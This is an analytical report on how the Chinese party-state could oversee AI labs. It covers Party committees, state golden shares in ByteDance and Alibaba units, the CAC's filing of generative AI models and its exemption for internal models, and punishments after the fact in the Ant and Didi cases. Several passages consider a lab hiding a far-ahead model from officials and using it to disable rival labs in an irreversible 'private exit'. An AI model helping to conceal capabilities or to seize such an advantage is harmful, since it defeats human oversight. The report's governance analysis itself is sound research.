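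Claims that DeepSeek is close to the Party rest on signs of official favour, which do not show whether there are Party members inside the laboratory. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) asserts "strong connections" and cites the official high-tech status of an affiliate of High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* adds that Liang attended a government forum in January 2025 and that DeepSeek's Beijing company helped draft a plan for national data security standards.

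Suppose a laboratory like this one had a model far ahead of its rivals and its managers wanted to hide it from the state. Party members on the training team would know how large the training run was and how well the model performed. The routine reports that Ma describes, on staff opinions and the company's difficulties, would not normally include test results, but a member who thought the model mattered to the country could report it without asking a manager. If the head of human resources sat on the committee, as at NetEase and CVTE, the committee might also notice researchers moving to a team that nobody would describe. The committee could not order the laboratory to stop, but it could alert officials who had that power.

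The founder could try to have a loyal manager elected Party secretary. Senior managers at NetEase appear to have strongly influenced who stood for its committee. According to Ma, in earlier years companies easily bypassed a junior secretary, while a senior manager in the post often put the business first. But a secretary who hid a project of national importance would risk detention by the discipline commission.

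Keeping Party members off the project would avoid that problem, but the laboratory would lose some of the few people able to do the work, and the members it left out might wonder why.

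## The state's 1 per cent stakes in ByteDance and Alibaba subsidiaries

A party organisation has no vote on a company's board, but a state body can get one by buying a small stake, usually about 1 per cent, with special terms attached. Chinese officials call this a special management share, and the press calls it a golden share. State-linked funds hold such shares in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, though not in the parent companies that foreign investors own.

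### From state newspapers to private platforms

In November 2013 the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on reform. Point 39 proposed experiments with special management shares in important state-owned media groups that were converting into companies. According to South China Morning Post's *China eases grip on media industry*, those groups were losing ground to social media, and the leadership was willing to let in private money as long as state assets stayed dominant. A special share would let the state sell part of a newspaper group and still control what the group published. The proposal did not cover private companies.

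In May 2016 the media regulator urged large video sites, including Youku and Tencent's, to sell between 1 and 10 per cent of their shares to state media groups, Global Voices reported. The sites were supposed to sign initial agreements by 10 June and complete the contracts by July. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, explained to the state-owned Global Times that most of the sites were private, and that the government could not punish them every day or close one at will without a backlash. A shareholder inside the company could object to a programme before it went out, he said, whereas officials outside usually found out afterwards. He Qinglian, an economist in exile, expected the shares to amount to nationalisation of private companies in strategic industries.

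In May 2017 the CAC included a system of special management shares in its rules for online news, translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017). Anyone who publishes, reprints or hosts news online needs a licence, and "news" includes comment on politics, the economy, military matters and foreign affairs. Article 6 applies the share system to licence holders "meeting conditions" and leaves the details to later rules. *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024), by the corporate data company Sayari, overstates this as an order to all online news providers.

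The licence, which lasts three years, gives the CAC its leverage. The holder must go back to the licensing office to change its editor-in-chief or its shareholders. Fines for breaking the rules are trivial, at most 30,000 yuan, but a platform that no longer meets the conditions can lose its licence. By October 2017 officials were pressing Tencent and Weibo, a Twitter-like social network, to sell stakes of 1 to 2 per cent, according to a Forbes article reposted in Climateer Investing's *Control* (2017). The purchases took much longer than the 2016 timetable had allowed.

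| Group | Unit | State-linked buyer | Date | New director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | Vehicle of a CAC-connected fund and two other state groups | April 2021 | Wu Shugang |
| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 2022 | Shi Yesen |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | Vehicle of the CAC's fund | 4 January 2023 | Zhou Mo |
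| Alibaba | Youku Film and Television, Shanghai | Vehicle of Zhejiang Media Group | By January 2023 | Jin Jun |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | Vehicle linked to the CAC's fund | October 2023 | Not known |

### ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary

The ByteDance stake is the best documented because the Financial Times obtained the papers and described them in a January 2023 article, which The Irish Times also published. The three state investors paid 2 million yuan for 1 per cent of the Beijing unit. That price valued the whole unit at 200 million yuan, a nominal sum for a company that held the licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The investors' vehicle, WangTouZhongwen, could nominate one of the unit's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary.

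The company's charter gives Wu a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers, the allocation of profits, and the choice and pay of the group's top three executives. The board must meet at least once a quarter and whenever Wu proposes it. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters, but one of them was Zhang Fuping, ByteDance's Party secretary and editor-in-chief, so two of the three directors answered to the Party in some way. Zhang was also a ByteDance executive, and there is no public record of a vote that forced him to choose between the Party and the company.

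Wu's power over content is much firmer. The company cannot appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who is in effect its chief censor, without his approval. The Financial Times described this as a right to appoint the editor-in-chief, but the bylaw it quoted gives Wu only a veto, which does not let him install his own candidate. He can also chair the unit's content safety committee or name its chair.

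Sayari, relying on press reports, links the purchase to the Trump administration's attempt to make ByteDance sell TikTok's American business. According to this account, Beijing wanted to secure control over TikTok's algorithm. The charter offers little support for that, because Wu's veto concerns Chinese platforms, which do not include TikTok.

ByteDance has consistently presented the unit as a purely Chinese business. It told the Financial Times that the unit had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". In 2022 its executives renamed the unit Douyin Information Service to distance Wu from the company's global products, according to two people briefed on the change.

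State ownership of ByteDance came up again when TikTok challenged the 2024 American law that required ByteDance to sell it or see it banned. TikTok's *Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) described ByteDance Ltd. as a privately held Cayman Islands company with mostly global institutional investors, in which the Chinese government had no stake, "directly or indirectly". This is compatible with the Beijing purchase, because a shareholder in a subsidiary owns no part of the parent. But Wu's seat still gave the state a voice in the subsidiary that ran ByteDance's largest Chinese apps.

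### Alibaba's two media units

The CAC's fund bought its 1 per cent stake in Guangzhou Lujiao on 4 January 2023. A new director named Zhou Mo joined the board the same day, and a mid-level CAC official has the same name. The fund's other backers include the state-owned financial group CITIC, China Post and China Mobile, according to a Bloomberg report in The Standard. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on the streaming service Youku and the web browser UCWeb.

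The buyer in Shanghai was an investment vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group, which took 1 per cent of Youku Film and Television and put one of its own executives, Jin Jun, on the board, according to the trade site Asia Fund Managers. Alibaba is based in Zhejiang province, so one of the two new shareholders in its subsidiaries came from its home province and the other from the central regulator.

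Other companies tried to influence who their state shareholder would be. Bilibili, a video site, wanted a buyer from Shanghai, while Tencent wanted one from its home city, Shenzhen, instead of the Beijing fund. Tencent seems to have failed. Sayari traced the vehicle that bought into Tencent's subsidiary in October 2023 to the same probable CAC officials who appear in the records of the fund's other purchases. The vehicle was registered in July 2022, six months before the press reported the talks.

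The terms at Alibaba are much less clear than at ByteDance. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content, and the Alibaba buyers may have obtained all of these. But terms vary, and Reuters reported in November 2022 that Kuaishou, a short-video company, said its state broadcaster shareholder had no veto over its business. The two purchases also concern a small part of Alibaba, its entertainment and culture arm, which brings in around 4 per cent of group revenue, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. Neither stake is known to give the state any rights over Alibaba's cloud or AI businesses.

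### What the 1 per cent buys

The state buys into the company that holds the licence because content regulation applies to that company. At Weibo, the internet content licence belongs to Weimeng. According to Weibo's Hong Kong listing document, four Chinese employees of Weibo or its parent Sina own 99 per cent of Weimeng, and the other 1 per cent belongs to WangTouTongDa, which Weibo calls "a third-party minority stake holder". Sayari traces WangTouTongDa to the CAC's fund, but places its stake in Weimeng Chuangke, a sister company that holds Weibo's investments.

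Chinese citizens own the licence holder on paper, and contracts pass control and profits to a parent in which foreigners can invest. Chinese internet companies were using this structure long before 2017, because China restricts foreign ownership in their industry. The 2017 rules likewise bar foreign-invested companies from providing online news. The state's 1 per cent stake has almost no financial effect on investors in the parent, but it changes who sits on the board of the company legally responsible for content.

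The state's 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's Beijing unit came with a third of the board seats and a veto over the editor-in-chief. An ordinary owner of 1 per cent would get 1 per cent of shareholder votes and no director. The state's rights come from the company's charter and have little to do with how much it paid.

The comparison with European golden shares is closer but still misleading. European governments that privatised companies often kept a special share so they could block a takeover or the sale of important assets. Chinese state bodies have bought into companies they never owned, and their rights reach into daily management. Global Voices lists pre-screening, investment decisions, new partnerships and senior appointments among the powers the regulator wanted in 2016. European governments also had to defend their shares in court, and in 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against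 Britain's share in BAA, the airport operator. A Chinese company that objected to a special management share would have to challenge it in courts under Party leadership, while depending on the CAC for its licence.

Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, told Global Finance that the stakes in Sina and ByteDance gave the government a director, a more direct say over content and vetoes over important corporate decisions. The ByteDance charter clearly supports her on the director and content. The evidence for a general veto is weaker, because the reported terms give Wu only a say and a vote on strategy, investment and mergers. No reported clause lets him choose the chief executive, order a change in research or halt a product by himself.

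### Whether Baidu has one

In May 2025 the chairmen of the House Select Committee on the CCP and Senate Committee on Aging (2025) asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. A table in their letter appears to mark Baidu as having a golden share, but they offer no support for this. Their profile of Baidu covers its party committee, a national AI laboratory and its work on maps, and mentions no state shareholding, buyer or director. Their profile of Alibaba discusses golden shares but dates them all to 2022, which is wrong for Guangzhou Lujiao.

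Baidu's annual report for 2025 (Baidu, 2026) lists its founder Robin Li and four independent directors as the parent's board. This does not refute the letter, because a special management share would normally put a director on the board of a licence-holding subsidiary. ByteDance's parent board would not show a state-appointed director either. Sayari did not include Baidu among its five cases in 2024, but it warned that Chinese company records do not explicitly mark golden shares. The tick in the table is therefore unconfirmed, and confirming it would require the names of a subsidiary and a state-linked shareholder.

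### A state director in an AI laboratory

The publicly identified special management shares are in businesses that run video sites, news apps, browsers and social networks, not in companies known mainly for AI research. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is a separate purchase, covered in that company's case. Sayari thought the system could spread to other industries, and the state already holds shares in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which both train leading AI models. A seat on one subsidiary's board gives no vote in its sister companies, so whether a state director has any authority over the researchers depends on which company employs them and owns their computers and model weights.

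Suppose the state took 1 per cent of the company that houses a leading laboratory, on Wu's terms. The new director would see investment plans, where a training run that needed thousands of extra chips would probably appear as a large expense. He could call a meeting to ask what the spending was for, and he would hear about a merger or a plan to sell the laboratory. The Forbes article also predicted that these shares would give the state "direct access to innovative technologies", but no reported term at ByteDance entitles Wu to source code or model weights.

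The director could see much more than he could block. The other directors could outvote him on at least some investment decisions, and a veto over the editor-in-chief would give him no control over a model that nobody outside the laboratory had used. If the laboratory's lead lasted two to nine months, the board might hold no more than three regular meetings in that time, and managers could leave test results out of the board's papers. Party members on the research team would probably learn about the model's abilities sooner than he would. His advantage over them is that he would have the right to demand an explanation from management and could take the answer back to the CAC.

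The CAC would also have more trouble getting a board seat at an AI lab than at a video platform. A company that only trains models and publishes no news does not need the licence that gave the CAC leverage over Douyin and Weibo. Managers who wanted to keep a state director away from their research could put it in such a company. But once they offered the model to the public, they would face a separate set of rules.

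## Registration of algorithms and generative AI models

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to file it with the CAC. Filing means submitting an algorithm or AI service to the regulator before or soon after launch. The requirement began as a way to keep track of news feeds and short-video apps, and it still depends on what a company offers to the public, not on how advanced its internal models are.

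### The rules since 2022

The first rules, in force since March 2022, cover recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose the next video, rank search results or assign orders to delivery drivers. Providers must file within ten working days of launching a service with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". The deadline falls after the launch, which suggests the drafters wanted to keep a register rather than approve services in advance.

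Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, covering software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, points out that both the company offering the product and the "technical supporter" supplying its model must file. A developer therefore cannot avoid filing by letting another company run the app.

The CAC and six other government bodies signed the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. According to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), services offered to the public must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and use training data and underlying models from lawful sources. Article 17 repeats the earlier rules' requirements to file and to carry out a security assessment. Under Article 19, providers must explain their training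 data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. Regulators can order a provider that refuses to correct a violation to suspend its service.

Regulators have added to these rules every year since. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and the amended Cybersecurity Law now has an article on AI, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In spring 2026 regulators issued measures on ethics review and on human-like services, and published a draft on digital humans, according to Han Kun (2026).

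The rules on human-like services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the rules. Providers must manage security from deployment to the end of the service and may not pass users' conversations to third parties.

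### How Ernie Bot reached the public

Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023, a month before the CAC published a strict first draft of the generative AI rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Baidu then quietly lobbied for changes. It opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, two weeks after the final version took effect.

Baidu's submission is confidential, but the usual procedure is fairly clear from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024 Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another and said the procedure kept changing, but a public chatbot generally went through these steps:

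1. The company files its algorithm through the CAC's website. A guide from the Guangzhou city government lists four papers: a signed undertaking, an account of how the company meets its security duties, a self-assessment and a text for publication. The lawyers regarded this stage as largely a formality.
2. The company makes a second, harder filing for the model with the provincial office of the CAC, which in Baidu's case is the Beijing office. It submits a security self-assessment, the user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
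3. It opens test accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies to do this.
4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. The provincial office forwards the filing to the national CAC, which gives the final acceptance and publishes a filing number.

A national security standard covers the labelling rules, the keyword list and the test questions. TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, wrote it after the Interim Measures came out, so Baidu had less guidance in August 2023 than a company would have now. A company applies the standard itself and submits the results. Officials then run their own tests, whose contents the CAC does not publish. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that these tests prioritise content control. Carnegie reports that specialised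 CAC teams audit how often models respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

Baidu has filed Ernie twice under the synthetic media rules, once as the provider of its app and website and once as technical supporter for business customers. A company that builds on someone else's filed model only has to register its app with a local office. Mercedes-Benz registered a voice assistant that runs on a ByteDance model this way, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

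By February 2026, filing took two months on average in Beijing, where officials had introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This average probably leaves out companies that are still trying to complete the process. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, because a company whose model falls short changes it and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. Such a company may therefore never receive a formal refusal that it could challenge.

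Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Law professor Angela Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many companies merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment concluded that regulators in practice treat filing more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model. The interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, which officials test before launch and can keep offline indefinitely. Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filing better.

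The CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. If a chatbot produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output, correct the model and report the incident.

### How strictly officials apply the rules

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the national CAC and registered another 955 apps or features with local offices, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). These totals do not measure how many models China has developed or how many companies work in the field, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. The earlier totals come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

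| Date | Generative AI services filed in total |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 |

The CAC publishes only the models it accepts, so the number that companies submitted without success is unknown. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 per cent of China's 305 models had completed filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online.

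Carnegie attributes changes in how strictly China regulates AI to the confidence of its leaders. In its account, regulation was minimal from 2017 to early 2020, when leaders thought China was still catching up in AI. A crackdown followed until late 2022, when many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States or passed it in some areas, and the economy seemed able to absorb the cost. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during a severe economic slowdown, officials relaxed controls again.

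The Interim Measures were looser than the April 2023 draft, which would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate. This is effectively impossible, and after scholars and companies objected, the final text required only "effective measures" to improve the data. The NDRC, the state planning agency, signed second after the CAC. Carnegie interprets this as a sign that economic growth had become more important relative to content control.

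Carnegie dates a fourth phase from early 2025, when DeepSeek's success restored the leaders' confidence while the economy remained weak. It expected this combination to make policy harder to predict. It also interprets faster approvals as a sign that officials now trust their ability to control what models write, and notes that a chatbot's mistake reaches one user at a time, while a social media post can reach millions. But approvals could also have risen because more companies applied, or because the CAC could not test so many models thoroughly. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up.

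Enforcement has grown along with the approvals. A national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models, among other abuses, and by that June platforms in Shanghai alone had taken down more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents. The law firm Merits & Tree reported in July 2026 that the first phase of a 2026 campaign had dealt with over 14,000 non-compliant AI products. According to Carnegie, control tends to tighten when leaders feel technologically strong. A Chinese company far enough ahead to secure an exit from AI risk alone would therefore probably be operating under tighter control.

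### What officials learn from a filing

The public part of a filing gives outsiders very little information. Weibo's entry for its list of trending topics describes an algorithm that adds up searches, discussion and sharing and multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, observed that anyone could have guessed this, so they studied the instruction manual for companies, whose screenshots show what information the CAC requests but does not publish.

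According to the manual, a company must name every data set it used for training, whether open-source or its own, and the source of the data. It must also disclose whether the algorithm processes personal information, including biometric data, and upload a security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that filing gave the government the algorithm itself or its code, although some observers had assumed it did. The manual predates the generative AI filing, which also gives officials the keyword list, the test questions and a chance to use the model.

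Officials may not understand everything they receive. Sheehan and Du cited a report that ByteDance employees had to explain an algorithm to the CAC with metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry would be useful, because the CAC could use it to learn what information it lacks and as a basis for demanding more. They compared it with the early efforts to control the internet, which outsiders often dismissed as futile before the government gradually made them work.

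Regulators therefore learn a lot about a public model's training data and content safeguards, but much less about whether it is dangerous. None of the documents listed above deals specifically with whether a model can break into computer networks, help someone make a weapon or speed up AI research. The security self-assessment could cover some of this. Sheehan and Du thought it might include misuse of generative models, though the emphasis of the 2022 rules made control of public expression a more likely focus. Officials with a test account might come across a dangerous ability, but only in the version the company gave them.

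### Models that stay inside the company

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes internal models by exempting companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI "but have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public", in AGORA's translation. The official Chinese text contains the same exclusion.

The exclusion covers internal use as well as research. A company could train a model far ahead of anything on the market and have it write code and design experiments for its own staff. The measures would not require the company to file this model, open a test account for officials or tell the CAC that it existed. They set no threshold of computing power or ability above which an internal model comes under the rules. If the company also ran a public chatbot, inspectors could ask how it had trained the chatbot, and the company could answer truthfully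 without mentioning the internal model.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise that the measures generally do not cover a tool used only by a company's own employees, but report disagreement about services for other businesses. One view is that a service is not open to the public if only a fixed group of business customers can use it, and only internally. The other is that "the public" can include businesses, especially if a company sells a standard service to any firm that wants it or its customers build it into products for outsiders. Some industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials had extended the harder filing to products meant only for business users.

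A developer could also sell only abroad, since the text applies to services for the mainland public. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while waiting for approval at home. However, technology exports have their own controls, including the October 2026 draft rules on AI models.

The exclusion especially suits a company planning a private exit, because such a company would want to keep its best system for itself anyway. But it only spares the company from reporting the model. Officials who learn of the model in other ways, for example from Party members on the staff, can still ask for a copy of the weights under the National Intelligence Law.

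Most of the newer rules leave this gap open. The December 2025 draft of the human-like services rules covered only services offered to the mainland public, and the labelling rules concern content that providers generate for users. The ethics measures, in force since 2 April 2026, come closest to closing the gap, because they apply based on what a company does, whether or not the public can use the result. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review the work, according to Latham & Watkins, an international law firm. Certain high-risk activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review.

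The August 2025 draft of these measures listed research on highly autonomous decision systems among the activities that need expert review. If officials applied that category to a leading internal model, the company would have to apply for review and disclose at least part of the project. But the company's own committee reviews the work first, and managers who wanted to hide a model could steer the committee towards classing it as ordinary software research. The committee's members would still know about the model.

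A general AI law could go further and require companies to report powerful models before anyone outside the company uses them. China has no such law yet, but in July 2026 the NDRC said it would speed up legislative work on one.

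## Ant Group and Didi: punishment after companies acted first

A public chatbot has to satisfy the CAC before launch, so officials can stop it in advance. Much of what a company does faces no such check, and officials can only respond afterwards. Two of the party-state's best-known confrontations with technology companies were over share sales. Officials stopped Ant Group's sale in 2020 before its shares began trading, and acted against the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021 after it had sold its shares.

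### Ant's listing

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. It was about to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise at least 221.1 billion yuan in the largest share sale ever, according to Yicai Global's *Bourses Halt Ant's Blockbuster IPO Days Before Trading Debut*.

On 24 October, the day after Ant set its share price, its founder Jack Ma spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai. According to a translation on the blog Interconnected, he likened the Basel Accords, the international rules meant to keep banks safe, to a club for the elderly. He accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral, and complained that regulators were managing an airport as they would a railway station. He also quoted Xi Jinping with approval.

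On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. Regulators also published draft rules for online lenders that week. The rules would limit loan sizes and make platforms fund much more of their lending themselves instead of relying on partner banks, according to BOFIT (2020), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies.

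The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on the evening of 3 November. In its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), it said the summons and the changing rules meant Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing, citing Article 26 of the registration rules for its technology board and Article 60 of its own review rules. The decision does not mention a right of appeal. The Hong Kong exchange halted its half of the listing without comment. On 5 November, Ant and its underwriters called off the sale themselves and promised refunds, which left Ant with little to contest.

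The securities regulator defended the suspension as a lawful step to protect investors (Shi 2020, *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse*). This defense has some merit, since buyers would have paid a price set before the draft lending rules came out. But the regulators had created the change of circumstances that the exchange cited, and they chose its timing.

The decision may have come from higher up. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally stopped the sale, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2020). A later Journal report, summarised in The Standard's *Princeling ties blamed for halt to Ants IPO*, said another motive was that relatives of former leaders, including a grandson of former president Jiang Zemin, held large stakes through a complicated ownership structure. Both reports cite unnamed officials.

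### Alibaba's fine and Ma's loss of control

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition authority, raided Alibaba on 24 December 2020. Johnson notes that the antitrust investigation had reportedly begun in July, three months before Ma's speech. The speech therefore probably did not start the case, though it may have made the outcome worse.

SAMR found that Alibaba had abused its dominance in online retail since 2015 by forbidding merchants to sell on rival platforms, which broke Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law. The law allows a fine of 1 to 10 per cent of annual sales. On 10 April 2021 SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan, or 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic sales.

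Alibaba had 60 days to ask SAMR to reconsider its decision or to sue in court, according to a Russian translation of the decision by HSE (2021), a Moscow university. Neither step would have suspended the penalty. Alibaba had to pay within 15 days or face a surcharge of 3 per cent a day, about 547 million yuan.

Alibaba had already waived its right to a hearing. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* notes that this let SAMR issue its final decision four days after presenting its objections. Alibaba accepted the fine on the day of the decision. In *A Letter to Our Customers and to the Community* (2021), it wrote that it was "full of gratitude and respect" towards the government and others who had supported its growth.

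Alibaba could afford the fine, which was roughly 40 per cent of one quarter's profit. The instructions that came with it may have mattered more. Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba* (2021) translates the 16 points, which range from neutral search algorithms to opening up data. They also required Alibaba to send SAMR a compliance report every year for three years. Several of the points went well beyond the conduct SAMR had investigated. SAMR, the CAC and the tax authority then summoned 34 other technology companies and urged them to correct their own practices.

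Financial regulators restructured Ant mainly through meetings. In December 2020 the four agencies accused it of exploiting gaps between regulations and told it to return to its origins in payments and set up a financial holding company. They summoned it again in April 2021, and the central bank announced that Ant would become a financial holding company under central bank supervision, according to Caixin's *Ant Group to Remake Itself to Fall in Line With Regulators* (2021). Ant had formally drawn up the restructuring plan itself, under the regulators' guidance, so it had no penalty decision to appeal.

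Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his voting power fell from 53.46 per cent to 6.208 per cent, according to Global Times' *Ant Group optimizes corporate structure as Jack Ma's voting share drops*. No other shareholder gained control. Ant described the change as an improvement in its governance. If officials asked for it, they did so in private. A week earlier, regulators had approved a plan that made a company owned by the Hangzhou government the second-largest shareholder in Ant's consumer finance unit, according to TechNode's *Jack Ma gives up control of Ant Group* (2023).

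### Didi's listing in New York

Didi listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. According to DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (2022), the company had reportedly ignored official warnings to delay. The listing did not need approval from any Chinese exchange, so officials who disliked it could not block it simply by refusing approval.

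On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of Didi under the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. People who already had the app could still order a car, but Didi could not sign up new users.

Didi then tried to move its listing to Hong Kong. China Briefing's *How Did Didi Run Afoul of China's Cybersecurity Regulators?* recounts that the plan was blocked over data security and that Didi's shares fell 44 per cent. In May 2022 shareholders voted to leave New York, with more than 90 per cent of votes cast in favour. The delisting was formally the shareholders' choice, and they had no official order to challenge.

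On 21 July 2022, after a year of investigation, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, and its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The 16 violations it listed did not include the New York listing. They all concerned personal data, such as collecting 107 million records of passengers' faces. The CAC also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and evading supervision, but kept its national security findings secret.

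The CAC relied partly on laws that did not apply when Didi listed. The Data Security Law took effect in September 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law in November. The CAC said it could use them because the violations had continued. The fine was over 4 per cent of Didi's annual revenue, and Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) notes that this was close to the 5 per cent maximum under the personal information law.

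The CAC's announcement does not mention an appeal. China's general administrative law lets companies ask for reconsideration or sue, but Didi would have had to challenge the agency that decided whether its apps could return, in a case whose most serious findings were secret. Didi fully accepted the decision the same day, according to *China fines Didi Global US$1.2 billion, ends year-long probe* (Pan and Feng, 2022). Its apps returned in January 2023.

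### Control before the act and after it

Officials responded quickly to the public acts that displeased them, and slowly to the conduct they eventually punished.

| What the company did | The state's response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ma's speech, 24 October 2020 | Summons, 2 November 2020 | 9 days |
| Ant's listing, due 5 November 2020 | Suspension, 3 November 2020 | 2 days before the act |
| Didi's listing, 30 June 2021 | Cybersecurity review, 2 July 2021 | 2 days |
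| Alibaba's ban on selling elsewhere, from 2015 | Raid, 24 December 2020 | About 5 years |
| Didi's data violations, from June 2015 | Fine, 21 July 2022 | 7 years |

Alibaba and Didi had openly grown large while breaking rules that officials later enforced. Large platforms probably commit enough violations that a regulator who wants to punish one can find grounds. The company usually can't show that the violation was a pretext, because the violation did happen.

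Ant and Didi both displeased officials by trying to sell shares, and officials knew both dates in advance. Ant needed a Chinese exchange to let its shares trade, so officials could stop the sale. Didi didn't, so they could only warn it and then make the listing so damaging that its shareholders abandoned it. They treated Manus, an AI company that tried to leave China, the same way as Didi, by undoing a step it had already completed.

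The state can control a company after it acts if the act can be undone, for example by making the company refund investors, leave an exchange or change its shareholders. Even then, the reversal is incomplete. Didi took almost a year to delist from New York, its investors lost heavily, and American regulators kept whatever information it had given them in order to list.

Punishment cannot undo some acts in AI. Once a company has published a model's weights, a fine cannot recover the copies. A private exit would also be irreversible, because a company that used its system to disable every rival laboratory would have finished before a regulator could open a case. The threat of punishment might not deter the company either, since it would have a decisive strategic advantage over the authorities. To prevent a private exit, the party-state has to intervene earlier, while the company still needs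 chips, money and staff and the authorities can still intimidate it.

This requires officials to know a company's plans in advance. Ant announced the date of its listing, as any company selling shares to the public must. A company preparing an exit would have no reason to announce anything, and the filing rules don't require it to report a model it uses only internally.

Officials can also start requiring approval once they notice a gap in the rules. In February 2022, revised cybersecurity review rules took effect that require any online platform holding personal information on more than a million users to pass a review before it lists abroad. But the requirement came only after Didi had listed, and a similar response would be too late to stop something a company needs to do only once.

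### Alignment in advance

Nye and Sun (2026), in the Jamestown Foundation article *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, argue that Chinese technology companies now match their business models, investment and public statements to the state's goals before anyone orders them to. They think companies often passively resisted direct orders, but that those that have seen what happened to Ant, Alibaba and Didi adjust on their own.

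Nye and Sun's main example of an older company doing this is Alibaba. On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading private entrepreneurs, including the heads of six technology companies, and told them to bring their thinking and actions into line with the Party's view of the economy. A week later Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Nye and Sun treat DeepSeek as a newer type of company that has fitted state priorities from the start.

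Besides fear, their explanation includes the state's control over much of the computing power that AI companies want. Shanghai offered 6 billion yuan in vouchers that could cover the full cost of renting computers for companies in favoured fields, and Shenzhen gave vouchers worth nearly 200 million yuan to more than 40 firms. Public loyalty helps a company keep this support, so executives have a reason to show it even when no one is threatening them.

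Political alignment is hard to tell from ordinary business sense. Alibaba probably didn't plan three years of spending in the week after the meeting, and it had good commercial reasons to spend. Its managers said they could not install AI servers as fast as customers ordered them. Nye and Sun claim that alignment now comes first and profit follows, but at Alibaba both favored the spending. A company that gave up a large profit to please officials, without being asked, would be better evidence for their claim.

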